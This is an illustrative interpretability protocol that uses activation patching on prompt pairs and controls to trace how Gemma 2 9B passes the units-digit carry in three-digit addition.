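The following protocol is an illustration, not a reported experiment. It suits a digit-tokenized model such as Gemma 2 9B, which got 98.5% of three-digit sums without carries right when Baeumel and colleagues tested it. The reference is 347 + 231 = 578 and the counterfactual is 347 + 235 = 582, both with the 5 already supplied:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
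|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3 | 4 | 7 | + | 2 | 3 | 1 | = | 5 |
| Counterfactual | 3 | 4 | 7 | + | 2 | 3 | 5 | = | 5 |

The measure is the logit of "7" minus the logit of "8" at position 9. Both tens columns contain 4 and 3, so the correct digit differs only because the units produce a carry in only one sum. The model can't infer that carry from the supplied 5, because the tens column doesn't carry into the hundreds in either sum.

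A script can generate a few hundred such pairs by changing one units digit so that the units sum rises from below 10 to 10 or more. The tens digits should sum to at most 8 and the hundreds digits to at most 9. The model should answer both prompts correctly, with and without the supplied digit.

The search works backwards through positions 7 to 9:

1. Use the logits at position 9 as the receiver and every head and MLP layer at that position as a sender. Freeze the other heads and let the MLP layers recompute. Gemma 2 9B has 672 heads and 42 MLP layers, so this takes 714 patched runs per pair.
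2. Use the inputs of the strongest heads as receivers. These are their queries at position 9 and their keys and values at positions 7, 8 and 9. The senders are the heads and MLP layers in earlier layers, at the same position as the input. If an MLP layer has a large effect in step 1, test which heads feed into it too.
3. Repeat step 2 for the heads that this reveals at positions 7 and 8, until the paths lead back to the changed digit.

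For a head in layer 30, counting from 0, step 2 has 510 senders and seven inputs, so it takes 3,570 patched runs per pair. Including the keys and values at all nine positions would raise that to 9,690 runs.

Position 7 is the first place where the model can add the two units digits. At position 8, it has to predict the hundreds digit, so it may already work out the carry there and later pass it to position 9, as in the multiplication model. Step 2 can show this transfer, which step 1 misses.

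The search can't find a head that carries only the 7 of 347, because that digit is the same in both prompts. Finding that head requires a pair of prompts that differ in the last digit of the first number, such as 347 + 235 = 582 and 342 + 235 = 577.

The basic control is 347 + 232 = 579, which changes the units digit without causing a carry. Patching from this prompt should leave the tens digit at 7. If it shifts that digit towards 8 as strongly as patching from the original counterfactual does, the effect isn't specific to the carry. A small shift would fit the noisy carry estimate that Wen and colleagues propose, since 7 + 2 is close to 10.

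This control doesn't distinguish a component that transmits the carry from one that transmits the second operand's units digit, or from one that writes the finished tens digit. Patching from other sums does. The last three columns show the tens digit to expect when the researcher patches each kind of component into 347 + 231:

| Source of the activations | Component carries the second units digit | Component carries the carry | Component writes the tens digit |
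|---|---|---|---|
| 347 + 235 = 582 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 347 + 232 = 579 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 342 + 235 = 577 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 349 + 231 = 580 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 327 + 235 = 562 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

For the last source, the researcher also has to record the logit of "6". Real components may not fall neatly into one column.

The other control is a pair of a different length, such as 1347 + 1231 = 2578 and 1347 + 1235 = 2582, with "25" supplied. The researcher can't copy activations between the shorter and longer sums, so this pair needs its own search. The researcher then checks whether the same heads read the same places, such as the units digit of the second operand. Sun's groups suggest that operands of unequal length are a harder test, such as 1347 + 231 = 1578 and 1347 + 235 = 1582, with "15" supplied. If different heads transmit the carry there, the original search found a circuit only for sums of two three-digit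 numbers.
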